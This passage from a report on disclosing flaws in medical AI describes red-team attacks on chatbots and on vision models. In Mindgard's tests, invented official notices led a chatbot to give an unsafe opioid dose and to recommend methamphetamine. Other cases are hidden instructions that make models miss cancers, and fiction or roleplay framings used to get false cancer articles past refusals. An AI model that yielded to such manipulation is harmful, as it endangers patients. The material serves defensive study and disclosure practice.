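Doctronic, a New York startup, runs a telehealth clinic and a public medical chatbot, and supplies the system in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. In January 2026, Mindgard's testers used typed messages to get the public chatbot to treat invented official notices as genuine. The chatbot then spread false claims about vaccines, tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment.

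According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the testers found the flaws on 9 January, the day they began. On 23 January, they asked Doctronic, by email and through a ticket on its website, how it preferred to receive a vulnerability report. The same day, an employee asked for more information, the testers sent a PDF describing the flaws, and the employee replied that the company's internal team now had it.

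On 25 January, two days after sending the report, Mindgard received an automated message saying that Doctronic had closed the ticket. Mindgard replied on 27 January that the company had not resolved the issue and that it intended to publish. On 29 January it received a second automated message saying the ticket was closed. Mindgard published on 3 March, 39 days after sending the report.

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* gives the same four January dates but attributes them to Mindgard, so it does not independently confirm them. Doctronic did not dispute the dates in the replies that Axios quoted. Axios reports that the 25 January message said the issue was resolved, while Mindgard's timeline mentions only the closing of a support request, which an automated system can do without anyone having examined the flaw.

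Doctronic handled the report poorly if this account is right, but Mindgard could also have done more. Mindgard's timeline shows no further attempt to reach Doctronic between 29 January and publication. It also shows no contact with CERT/CC or with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot and could have asked Doctronic for an answer. Mindgard states that it shared its findings with "the relevant parties", but the timeline lists only Doctronic.

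### What the Doctronic test showed

Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, responded that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the restricted system that renews prescriptions in Utah. He told MedCity News, in *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, that the Utah system identifies the drug from the patient's medical records and can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of 190. He said it also checks doses against outside databases and refers unusual cases to a physician. He told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programmes. He said that persuading the chatbot to produce unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription".

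Utah's AI office also distinguished the tested chatbot from the pilot system. It told MedCity News that it took the report seriously and had required several layers of safeguards because it knew about such risks before the pilot began.

If Pavelle's description is accurate, the OxyContin example could not have led to a renewal in Utah. Mindgard did not show otherwise. Its testers used their own research accounts, requested no prescriptions and avoided real patients' consultations. This was the ethical choice, but it left the later safeguards untested. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, conceded that the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the two systems "reassuring" but "not conclusive", because the description comes from the company itself.

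The reply also does not settle concerns about the flaw in the public chatbot, which people inside and outside Utah use for medical advice. Axios reported that a manipulated session could affect the system's summaries. Pavelle answered that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it. A physician would probably notice a tripled opioid dose, but might miss a smaller change to a less familiar drug. In their published replies, the founders did not claim to have repaired the public chatbot, and Mindgard said in March that the chatbot's flaws persisted.

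Mindgard gave examples of unsafe answers but no success rate, so its results do not show how often the manipulation works. Users who tried it would mostly endanger themselves, unless someone else had access to their session. In terms of the four probabilities set out earlier, the test showed only that a dangerous answer was possible once the misleading text was in the conversation. The probability that someone would then act on such an answer is unknown.

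After about three months, Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every prescription request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. The office concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". This assurance is limited because a typical user does not try to manipulate the system.

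A manipulated answer would be more dangerous in the third phase, when physicians are due to review only 5% to 10% of renewals. Before that phase starts, an independent team should therefore test the renewal system itself, using a copy that cannot send prescriptions to a pharmacy.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). Pavelle replied that Doctronic was following the process as designed, with physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase. The state refused to stop the pilot (The Next Web, *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*). It is unclear how much Mindgard's findings influenced the board, which had not expected the January launch and had wider concerns about safety. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes to the pilot, including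 outside validation of the reported data and the removal of one drug. These changes would improve oversight but would not make a chatbot harder to manipulate.

### Heidi Health

Mindgard's attempt to report a flaw to Heidi Health also began badly. About 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments use Heidi's software to write clinical notes. On 3 February 2026, Mindgard's testers found that typed messages could override the software's restrictions, including the one against making diagnoses.

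According to Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, the testers asked Heidi on 19 February how to report the flaw. Heidi first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability disclosures. Mindgard answered that it would publish if the company offered no way to get the flaw fixed. Heidi then referred the matter to its compliance team, and its security team asked for the details the same day.

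Mindgard sent the details on 23 February. The security team replied that day that the finding was relevant and that its new safeguards blocked the attack. It also gave the testers access to a staging system, a separate copy for testing changes. On 1 March, Mindgard confirmed that the problems it had reported were gone. It published on 18 March.

This does not prove that the report led to the repair. In *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Green reports that Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, said the company had identified the problem and its fixes before Mindgard made contact. Mindgard's timeline is compatible with his account, since Heidi could hardly have designed new safeguards on the day it received the details and may have introduced them at any time after 3 February, when the attack still worked. The case does show that access to a test system can settle whether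 a repair works, a question Mindgard and Doctronic never resolved.

Welsh called Mindgard's article "an overclaim". He said the behaviour was a known property of language models, not a vulnerability in Heidi's product, and warned that exaggerated findings make companies less willing to deal with researchers. He had a good argument about the harm, since harm required someone to manipulate their own session and then act on the answer. Both Heidi and New Zealand's health service said the test had exposed no patient data.

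His other point is harder to accept, because a weakness common to all language models can still need a safeguard in a medical product, as Heidi's new safeguards suggest. In its disclosure policy, dated the same month as Mindgard's article, the company asks people to report vulnerabilities including prompt injection and manipulation of its AI features.

### Official routes

A team that gets no answer from a company can report the flaw to a public body. The main reporting routes differ in what they cover and who may use them.

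| Route | What it covers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, United States | Flaws affecting critical infrastructure, including medical devices and AI | Anyone, anonymously if they wish |
| FDA voluntary reports, United States | Security problems with medical devices | Clinicians, patients and caregivers |
| FDA mandatory reports, United States | Events that device law requires organisations to report | Manufacturers, importers and health facilities |
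| National device authorities, European Union | Incidents involving medical devices | Manufacturers, clinicians and patients |
| Yellow Card scheme, United Kingdom | Problems with medical devices, including software | Clinicians, patients and manufacturers |

CISA is the most useful American route for an independent researcher. It takes reports through VINCE, a secure website that Carnegie Mellon University hosts. The agency checks the report, works with the company on a fix and gives users time to install it before publishing the flaw. An anonymous reporter can join discussions of the case, though less fully.

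The FDA's forms are less suitable for a researcher who is neither a clinician nor a patient. The agency's rules can still help, because they oblige some manufacturers to prepare for outside reports. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the federal device law has required a company seeking approval for a "cyber device" to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale. The plan must include procedures for coordinated disclosure, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A cyber device can connect to the internet, contains software the company has validated, installed or authorised, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains what applicants should submit and replaced the June 2025 version.

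In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to maintain disclosure policies, as CISA and its partners note in their guide. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the Act's duties apply only from December 2027, but manufacturers must start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026. The Act exempts products that fall under the EU's medical device regulations, so a team that finds a flaw in a regulated diagnostic system would look to those regulations and the national authority. The Act may cover a health app that is not a medical device.

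The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the joint guide, but it is only advice and does not oblige companies to answer a researcher. The Yellow Card scheme, run by the country's medicines and devices regulator, lets clinicians and patients report a device that has behaved dangerously. It was designed mainly for problems that arise in use, so a researcher reporting a laboratory finding may need to explain clearly how it could affect a patient.

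### Products that regulators do not treat as medical devices

Many of these routes depend on whether a product is legally a medical device, which is often unclear for language models. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Doctronic's use in Utah met the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic maintained that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. When the institute's article was published, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not communicated with the agency.

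If a product is not a device, section 524B does not require its maker to have a disclosure procedure, and the maker does not have to file device reports. The FDA is also less likely to warn hospitals about it. The agency's list of cybersecurity alerts from 2013 to January 2025 includes pacemakers, insulin pumps and patient monitors, but no chatbots.

Utah's AI office oversaw the Utah pilot and can require changes. The Next Web argued that a body responsible for encouraging the use of AI should not be the main judge of whether a prescription system is safe. A second regulator would help, because an office that has approved a pilot may be reluctant to conclude that the pilot is dangerous.

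Regulators usually classify software by the purpose its maker intends, so an AI scribe such as Heidi's, which is sold for writing notes, can remain outside device law even if someone can make it suggest a diagnosis. Green reported that Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, was reviewing Heidi's software. In *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries*, Attwooll (2026) reported that the regulator's review of AI scribes was still under way in July 2026, and that newly released government papers showed officials were uneasy about how little oversight the products received.

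A team that finds a flaw in an unregulated product can still report it to CISA or CERT/CC. It can also tell the hospital or health service that bought the product, because the buyer may be able to demand a repair under its contract or stop using it. If the flaw exposes patient records, a privacy regulator may have authority even when the device regulator does not. A consumer chatbot has no hospital customer, so the developer and a coordinator such as CERT/CC may be the only practical contacts.

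### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testing someone else's system can be illegal even if the tester wants to help. The joint guide names two American laws that companies have to consider, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, warns that researchers may fear legal reprisal and that some may choose not to report.

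A company can reduce this fear with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules. CISA and its partners suggest wording in which the company treats such research as authorised and agrees to make this known if someone else sues. Another party, such as a hospital or the developer of the underlying model, could still sue. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but it does not prevent private lawsuits.

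A team should read the conditions of a company's safe harbour before it starts testing. Under Heidi Health's policy, testers lose protection if they share details with third parties before the disclosure process is complete. Yet the company also tells testers to report flaws in outside services directly to the vendors, and its safe harbour does not cover those flaws. A tester who traced a problem to another company's general model could therefore lose protection by telling that company. The same condition could discourage a tester from warning a hospital.

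Heidi's rules on testing live systems are also inconsistent. The main policy excludes such tests without written permission, while guidelines updated in June 2026 allow manual tests from the tester's own account. The company invites questions by email, and a written answer about which rule applies would protect a tester better than guessing. The team should also ask for permission to contact the model's developer, affected hospitals and regulators.

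### Testers who profit from a flaw

The best-known dispute over testers' motives in medical security began in 2016, when the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters in return for a share of any profits, rather than reporting them to St. Jude. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, betting that their price would fall, and published the claims that August, after which the price fell. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation, while researchers at the University of Michigan questioned part of the evidence.

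The FDA later confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities. It issued a warning in January 2017. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, released an update for the pacemakers in August 2017, and another update followed in April 2018. The agency knew of no patient whom an attack had injured or killed.

The firms had a financial reason to surprise the manufacturer, though this did not make their findings false. Reporting the flaws privately would have made their bet less profitable, but it might have led to a repair before the public learned of the problem. Patients instead heard about it a year before the pacemaker update was available.

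Mindgard also had a commercial interest, because it sells tools for testing AI systems and alarming results can attract customers. Its conflict was weaker than MedSec's because Mindgard could report privately first, as it did in both cases, and still benefit from publicity later. It still had a reason to choose dramatic examples, and Doctronic and Heidi had a reason to play them down. Readers can judge such claims better if testers disclose who paid for the work, whether they sell a related service and whether they hold shares in the company they tested or its competitors.

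Payment from the developer can create a conflict of interest. Heidi may reward testers at its discretion, but a tester who demands money before disclosing a flaw loses the safe harbour, which is a reasonable protection against extortion. Developers can also use contracts to keep testers quiet. CISA and its partners advise companies against blanket non-disclosure agreements and fixing flaws without telling customers. A team should accept a reward or access to a test system only if it remains free to warn hospitals and to publish when the embargo ends.

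## Deciding what to publish and how to justify it

When an embargo ends, the team still has to choose how much of its work to release, from a short warning to everything, including the program that produces the attack. Releasing too little is easier to correct than releasing too much, because a team that starts with a summary can add the prompts later but cannot recall them once others have copied them.

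### Five levels of release

Each level in the table normally includes everything above it. The entries are judgements about typical flaws.

| Level | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | What other researchers can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning: the product, the kind of wrong answer and a precaution | Hospitals and patients can take more care | Knowledge that a weakness exists | Almost nothing |
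| Aggregate results: success rates, models tested and access needed | Buyers can compare products | A guide to the weakest products | Whether the figures are consistent |
| Redacted examples: real cases without the part that makes them work | Clinicians can learn what manipulation looks like | A pattern to imitate | Whether the examples fit the description |
| Full prompts and data | Developers and hospitals can test their own systems | Material to copy, if the flaw works through text | The result, on any model they can still use |
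| Working code | Developers can quickly test new models and repairs | Attacks on new cases with little skill | The whole method, including programming errors |

How much each step helps an attacker depends on the flaw. Withholding the code for altered images protects more people than withholding the prompts for a misleading conversation, which protects few.

Publishing data can also be much safer than publishing code. An altered X-ray misleads a model about only one patient, and an attacker will usually want to alter a different patient's scan. But a misleading passage about a drug could affect a model's answers for every patient who takes it.

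A team could test how much protection withholding prompts or code would provide by giving the draft paper without them to a colleague with roughly the skills of a likely attacker. The colleague would then try to recreate the attack on an isolated system. If they succeed in an afternoon, withholding the material mostly inconveniences honest researchers, but if they are still stuck after a month, it probably protects patients.

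### Hidden instructions in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, published their prompts and data in full. They tested whether an added instruction could make a model overlook cancer, using images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanoma and microscope images of tumour tissue.

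The instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. It appeared in the user's text, in the image or in one sent just before it, sometimes in tiny or nearly invisible lettering. The table gives the percentage of answers that missed the lesion.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
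| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Even without the attack, the four models missed so many cancers that no hospital should have relied on them, and the attack made all four much worse. Reminding the models to follow the highest ethical standards cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but it did not protect the other three.

Clusmann and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that they wanted to encourage defences and make the risks of language models public. They ran every attack in a simulation and warned readers not to use the techniques in real settings "without proper authorization". The statement does not mention a report to the models' developers.

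The warning may deter a curious student, though it will not stop a criminal. It also makes clear that publication does not give anyone permission to test a hospital's live system. It would be more useful if it listed who can give permission, such as the hospital and the company that runs the model.

Releasing the prompts was probably reasonable. The attack adds a plain instruction to an image, which any reader of the abstract could try, so withholding the wording would have made the result harder to check without making the attack much harder to copy. The bigger obstacle for an attacker is getting access to the image before the model processes it, for instance at an outside imaging centre that sends scans to the hospital.

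### An image attack with public source code

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) released the source code for a more difficult attack. They made small changes to the background of medical images, leaving the area a doctor would examine untouched. They computed the changes using freely available models, then tried the altered images on six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target model's inner workings, but does need to control the image.

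The test set had 1,000 images. In one example, altering a scan changed a model's output from a possible brain tumour to a normal scan. The team rated attacks with a combined score, which rises when the diagnosis is wrong but plausible and the altered image looks like the original. On the open model InternVL, the new attack scored 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the best earlier method.

The paper's claim about GPT-5 is less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues write that their score of 0.408 nearly doubles the strongest earlier result, 0.225, but their results table lists an earlier method at 0.330, which would make the improvement about 25%.

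In the ethics statement, the team acknowledged that someone could use the method to produce dangerous misdiagnoses. It said it was releasing its findings and source code to expose the weakness before anyone exploited it. The statement does not mention notifying developers or setting conditions on the use of the code.

The purpose justifies publishing the findings better than publishing the code, because hospitals can learn from the findings without the code. The findings show that a scan may mislead a model even when the diseased area is unaltered, and that the attack may work less well on pathology slides, which have little background to alter. They also show that common ways of cleaning an image before the model processes it weakened the attack, but did not stop it, on the two open models for which the paper gives figures.

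The team could have given developers altered images to test their models on. These would show whether a model is vulnerable without giving anyone the means to alter a new patient's scan. Researchers already have to apply for access to some of the original images, so the team could have shared altered copies under similar conditions. It could then have released the code to developers and vetted researchers who wanted to check the method.

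Clusmann's team included a warning with an attack that almost anyone could recreate, while Ghosh's team announced no restrictions on one that requires expertise. Both teams justified publishing by saying that openness helps defenders, but neither explained why defenders needed the most detailed material it released.

### The molecules that researchers withheld

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of withholding in AI research on medicines. In six hours, software built to find medicines proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers made none of these substances. They published a general account of the experiment but not the list of molecules.

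The list of molecules would have been of little use to defenders. The researchers wanted to warn other scientists that drug-discovery software could design poisons, and scientists could understand that warning without seeing any formulas. No company needed the list to fix a product. But a chemist with bad intentions might have found something on it worth making.

Because the researchers withheld the list, outsiders cannot check how many of the 40,000 molecules the software predicted would really be poisonous. The paper still showed anyone with similar software that the experiment was possible. In Bostrom's terms, the researchers accepted an idea hazard and avoided a data hazard.

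The developer of a flawed medical chatbot needs working examples, but the research team can send those privately. The main remaining reason to publish them is that other researchers may want to check the work.

### Reproducibility on an ordinary computer

Wang, Zhang and Yagemann (2025) of Ohio State University argue in *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* that such checks should be much cheaper. They write that existing security tests require expensive processors, paid access to commercial models or protected patient data, which excludes many researchers from a field that benefits from broad participation. Their proposed test would run on an ordinary computer with free models and invented patient records.

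The paper proposes a test and reports no results. The test would cover attempts to obtain dangerous medical advice and to extract private information. It would group scenarios by clinical risk, with emergency medicine, pharmacology and psychiatry in the highest group. Graders would score each answer from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (complete compliance) and count a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

The argument about cost is sound. A doctor at a small hospital may notice weaknesses that a large laboratory would miss, and invented records remove a real obstacle to privacy research. The complaint about protected data is weaker, because the paper's own comparison marks all five existing tests it lists as usable without ethics board approval.

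The choice of models is a more serious problem. The framework would start with GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and a smaller version of it. Developers had not yet begun training such models to refuse harmful requests, so a scale that measures refusal would reveal little about them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither model is specialised for medicine and suggest testing commercial systems later. Results on GPT-2 would be easy to reproduce, but a hospital would not learn much from them about the chatbot its patients use.

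Even with every prompt, another researcher can repeat a test of a commercial system only while the company still offers the same version of the model. A downloadable model with a recorded version number stays available, so a team can make its work easier to check by including at least one in its tests, as Manczak and colleagues did with MedGemma.

The proposal does not discuss how someone might misuse the framework. This matters little while the target is GPT-2, since nobody relies on it for medical advice. If the project grew into a public library of prompts that worked on current chatbots, the low cost that helps researchers would also help people who wanted to misuse those chatbots. The organisers could publish the scoring rules, the invented records and the testing software, and give prompts that still worked on deployed systems only to people who explained why they needed them. This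 would still remove most of the expense that keeps researchers out.

### What conferences and journals ask

Authors also have to follow the rules of the journal or conference where they publish. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a code of ethics and a checklist that authors complete. NeurIPS says the code informs the checklist and covers both harm from the research process and a paper's wider effects on society.

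Two checklist questions deal most directly with misuse. The first is whether the paper discusses negative effects on society. Under the guidance, authors should point out any direct path to harmful uses, and possible remedies include restricted release and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". The second is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer yes, no or not applicable. In its 2025 advice to authors, NeurIPS added that a paper does not need a separate section on broader impacts. It also does not require authors to release code, as long as they give readers some reasonable way to check the results.

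ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), uses a checklist largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Authors must also discuss the limitations of their work and its potential effects on society, good or bad.

USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, asks for more. Its 2026 rules required an ethics analysis based on stakeholders, the people and organisations the research could affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Authors also had to confirm that their plans after publication were ethical, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. For 2027, USENIX will ask reviewers to judge the ethics of both the research and its implications, and may reject a paper on those grounds.

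For 2026, USENIX also required authors to make data and code available during review or explain why they could not. It rejects papers, even after accepting them, if authors withhold these materials without a satisfactory reason. USENIX allows exceptions for ethical concerns and gives the example of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the vendor has not yet had a chance to fix. A team that finds an unrepaired flaw in a medical chatbot could make a similar case for keeping its prompts private, but it would still have to share the rest, such as its scoring software.

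Medical journals seem to have no shared rule on publishing AI vulnerabilities. Their ethics requirements mainly protect the people who take part in a study. Clusmann and colleagues, for example, described their ethics approval and the consent arrangements for the images before discussing misuse. A test on exam questions has no participants, so a team can satisfy these requirements without considering the patients a published attack might harm.

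Some journals ask about misuse. Nature Portfolio, whose titles include *Nature Communications*, has a reporting form for life-science papers with a section on dual-use research, which covers whether misuse of the information could threaten public health. The experiments listed as concerning are biological, such as making a vaccine ineffective, so researchers submitting a paper on chatbots could easily assume the section does not apply to them.

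### Answering "not applicable"

A checklist answer may reveal little. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how clearly and kindly two language models explain a diagnosis. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "not applicable" to the question about safeguards because their evaluation method "poses no risk". They also wrote that the paper released no new assets, although they announced the release of code and data in the abstract.

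Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, tested a small model that drafts clinical notes. They gave the same answer about safeguards, but their reason was that they were releasing no model or dataset. NeurIPS defines that answer as meaning that the paper poses no such risk, which is a different claim. The team answered "no" to the question about effects on society and said that the paper did not discuss them.

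Neither paper describes an attack, so their answers about safeguards probably put nobody in danger. But the same answer could appear in a paper that does describe one. The safeguards question lists language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples of risky releases. A team with a thousand misleading medical passages might decide that the question doesn't apply because its files are none of these. That would be a poor reading, since the list is not exhaustive, but the form would still look complete.

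NeurIPS could make that harder by requiring anyone who answers "not applicable" to list what they are releasing and explain why nobody could use it to hurt a patient. Yao's team would have needed only two sentences to do this, and might have noticed the contradiction about its code.

### What the reviewers of one attack paper discussed

Reviewers can ask about misuse even when no form requires it. In the reports *Nature Communications* published on Yang and colleagues' study of hidden instructions and poisoned training data, none of the three reviewers asked whether the paper could help an attacker. The reports appear under the manuscript's earlier title, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, and another journal had considered the paper first.

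Some reviewers' requests would have given an attacker more detail. A reviewer at the earlier journal complained that the paper did not explain clearly enough how the team had created its attack examples, and the team pointed to the pages that described the process and the prompts. Another reviewer wanted the code divided into parts to make the experiment easier to repeat. These ordinary scientific requests probably improved the paper, but nobody discussed whether every reader should get the extra detail.

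In the most useful exchange, a reviewer's suggestion led the team to test rewording the input, the partial defence described earlier. The team also published the way around it. Reporting the weakness was right, because a hospital might otherwise have trusted the defence too much. But the published file contains no discussion of how much detail the hospital needed, although this exchange was a natural place for it.

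The reports may not show everything, because comments from the earlier journal survive only where the team quoted them in its replies, and editors may have considered misuse privately. The only thing the team said it could not share was the original patient notes, because of the database's privacy rules.

### What the MedQA-Followup ethics statement leaves out

The authors of MedQA-Followup did write about misuse. Their ethics statement, a single paragraph, makes three claims that bear on publication.

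The first claim is that the added passages remain medically accurate, so the work does not create tools for malicious misinformation. The paper does not report checking this. The claim also does not cover the full instructions for generating the passages, which the paper includes. Someone could adapt these instructions to a real medical question and drop the request for factual information, so they are closer to a tool for misinformation than the passages are.

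The second claim is that adversaries could exploit the weaknesses to compromise medical AI systems. Manczak and colleagues deserve credit for saying so, but their sentence leaves out who would be harmed and what access an attacker would need. Without those details, a reader could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The third claim is that transparent documentation is "essential" for developing defences. This is convincing if documentation means describing and measuring the weakness, since developers could hardly train their models against a problem that nobody had described. It is less convincing as a reason to publish the full instructions, because the team could have sent those only to the developers of the five models. The paper mentions no report to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though the team may have sent one.

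A better argument for publishing the instructions appears only in an appendix, where the team says it provides them for reproducibility. This is a good reason because the published instructions let outsiders find the missing requirement. The ethics statement would have been stronger if the team had included this argument there and weighed it against the risk.

Full publication was probably defensible in this case, because an attacker could produce similar messages and passages without the team's instructions. The weakest decision was to publish without any recorded notice to the three companies, since a few emails would have taken the team almost no effort.

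### A stronger statement

The redraft below uses only facts from the paper and marks the rest as blanks for the team to complete.

> An attacker has to add a message to a conversation after the model has answered. Any user can do this and would mostly mislead themselves. Another person could do it by placing text in a source that the system reads, but the authors did not test this in a deployed product. GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, and the authors required those supporting an incorrect answer option to be medically accurate. This requirement does not cover passages that cast doubt on the correct answer or propose a diagnosis outside the options. [Blank: number] clinicians read a random sample of [blank: number] passages and found [blank: number] errors. The authors [blank: corrected, removed or kept] the faulty passages. The colleagues and senior clinicians in other messages are invented,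 and the exam questions contain no patient data. The authors notified OpenAI on [blank: date, or "not notified"], Anthropic on [blank: date, or "not notified"] and Google on [blank: date, or "not notified"]. The companies replied that [blank: replies, or "no reply"]. The authors are publishing the instructions for generating passages so that others can check the method, although someone could adapt them to produce misleading text about a real treatment. They considered limiting access to [blank: items, or "nothing"] and decided [blank: decision and reason]. They withheld [blank: items and release date, or "nothing"]. They tested no repair, and all five models were vulnerable when tested. The authors did this work at Dynamo AI, which [blank: sells or does not sell] related products. Readers can report misuse to [blank: contact].

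The redraft is longer than the original but would still fit on the single page that USENIX Security allows. It would be useful even if several answers were unflattering. Having to write "not notified" three times might prompt the authors to send the emails before submitting the paper. If they wrote that no clinician had read the passages, a reviewer could ask for a sample check.

The blanks also make the statement easier to verify, because a developer can confirm or dispute the date of a report, while a reader has no way to test a belief that transparency is essential. The line about withheld items would let other researchers request them, and with a contact for reporting misuse, the team might hear about problems after publication.

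## Checking whether the flaw was fixed or misused

A developer may say a flaw is fixed when the fix works only on the examples in the report. The team that found the flaw is well placed to check, because it has the original prompts and knows how it scored the answers. During the embargo, the team can test a separate copy of the product, as Mindgard did with Heidi Health. It should also test the live product, which may differ from the copy and will change with later updates.

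### How to repeat the test

The team reruns the original prompts and scores the answers by the original rules. If it counted dangerous answers with a disclaimer as failures the first time but not the second, the failure rate could drop without any change in the model.

It also records the date, the model version and the website, app or programming connection used to reach the model. Two products can run the same model behind different filters. In *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT wrote false articles about cancer on request while Microsoft's Copilot refused, although both ran on GPT-4. Results also go out of date quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a January study in which even the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated medical claims, but noted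 in April that companies had since updated many of the models.

Chatbot output is partly random, so the team runs each prompt several times. It starts a new conversation for each run because earlier messages can affect the answer.

To detect a narrow repair, the team needs prompts that the developer has never seen. Before reporting the flaw, it can write two sets of prompts that exploit the same weakness but differ in wording and medical topic, and send the developer only the first. The team should run both sets before the repair, since the old version may soon disappear. If the repaired system resists the first set but not the second, the developer has probably blocked particular wording. The team can share the second set after the re-test.

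A system that refused every question would pass all these tests, so the team also asks ordinary questions related to the flaw. If the repair was meant to stop false claims about sunscreen, the team might ask which sunscreen is safe for a baby, or request a list of common sunscreen myths for a clinic leaflet. A clinician should read the answers, because a vague reply can be as unhelpful as a refusal.

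### A worked comparison

Suppose a team tests a chatbot before and after a repair, with these invented results.

| Test | Before | After | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to the original prompts | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | −45 | −57 to −33 |
| Dangerous answers to the unseen prompts | 58 of 100 | 45 of 100 | −13 | −27 to +1 |
| Refusals of ordinary questions | 4 of 200 | 18 of 200 | +7 | +3 to +11 |

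If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions before and after, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts, the interval is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The repair clearly worked on the original prompts. On the unseen prompts, the interval for the improvement includes zero, so the team cannot be confident that it helped. The two improvements differ by 32 points, with an interval of about 14 to 50, which is good evidence that the repair is narrow.

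The extra refusals may matter more than they seem to. If the chatbot receives 100,000 ordinary questions and ten attacks each week, the repair prevents one to five dangerous answers a week and adds about 7,000 refusals. A developer might still accept this if the dangerous answers could kill someone, but it should look for a better repair.

The formula assumes one result per prompt. If the team runs each prompt five times, it should first average the five results for each prompt, because 20 prompts run five times provide less information about the flaw than 100 different prompts. The formula also treats the two rounds as separate samples. A paired analysis, which compares each prompt's results across the two rounds, would usually give a narrower interval.

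### False cancer articles on request

The study by Menz and colleagues in *The BMJ* is an early example of researchers reporting a weakness in chatbots and then testing again. It concerned disinformation, which is false content created to mislead. The user wanted the false text, and the potential victims were people who might read it later.

In September 2023, the team asked five chatbot services for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. The posts had to look scientific and include journal references, invented if necessary, and testimonials from a doctor and a patient. The team sent each service 40 direct requests for posts aimed at young adults, parents, older people or people newly diagnosed with cancer.

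ChatGPT wrote all 40 articles. Google's Bard, then running PaLM 2, wrote 37 in 23 minutes, and Meta's Llama 2 (accessed through HuggingChat) wrote 36. Together, the three tools produced 113 articles from 120 requests, totaling more than 40,000 words. Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 (accessed through Poe) refused every direct request. Each also refused 80 further requests in which the team presented the article as fiction or asked the chatbot to play a doctor who believed the claims.

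The team sent the developers the prompts and the resulting text, asked them to confirm receipt, and sent a reminder after seven days. The developers of the three tools that had written the articles did not acknowledge the reports. Anthropic and Poe acknowledged them, although Claude had refused to write the articles.

Twelve weeks after the first test, the team repeated a smaller version of it, with five requests on each topic. Bard, which by then ran on Gemini Pro, still complied with direct requests, as did Llama 2. ChatGPT now complied only when the team used one of the rewordings. Copilot, which had refused everything in September, now wrote the articles when asked directly. Claude 2 still refused.

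The study's summary gives a refusal rate of 5% (7 of 150 requests) for the three failing tools across both rounds. All seven refusals came from September, so the figure apparently leaves out ChatGPT's refusals of direct requests in December. BMJ Group said in its press release that the team had observed no improvement after 12 weeks. This oversimplified the results, since ChatGPT had become somewhat harder to misuse.

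### Why the study cannot isolate the effect of reporting

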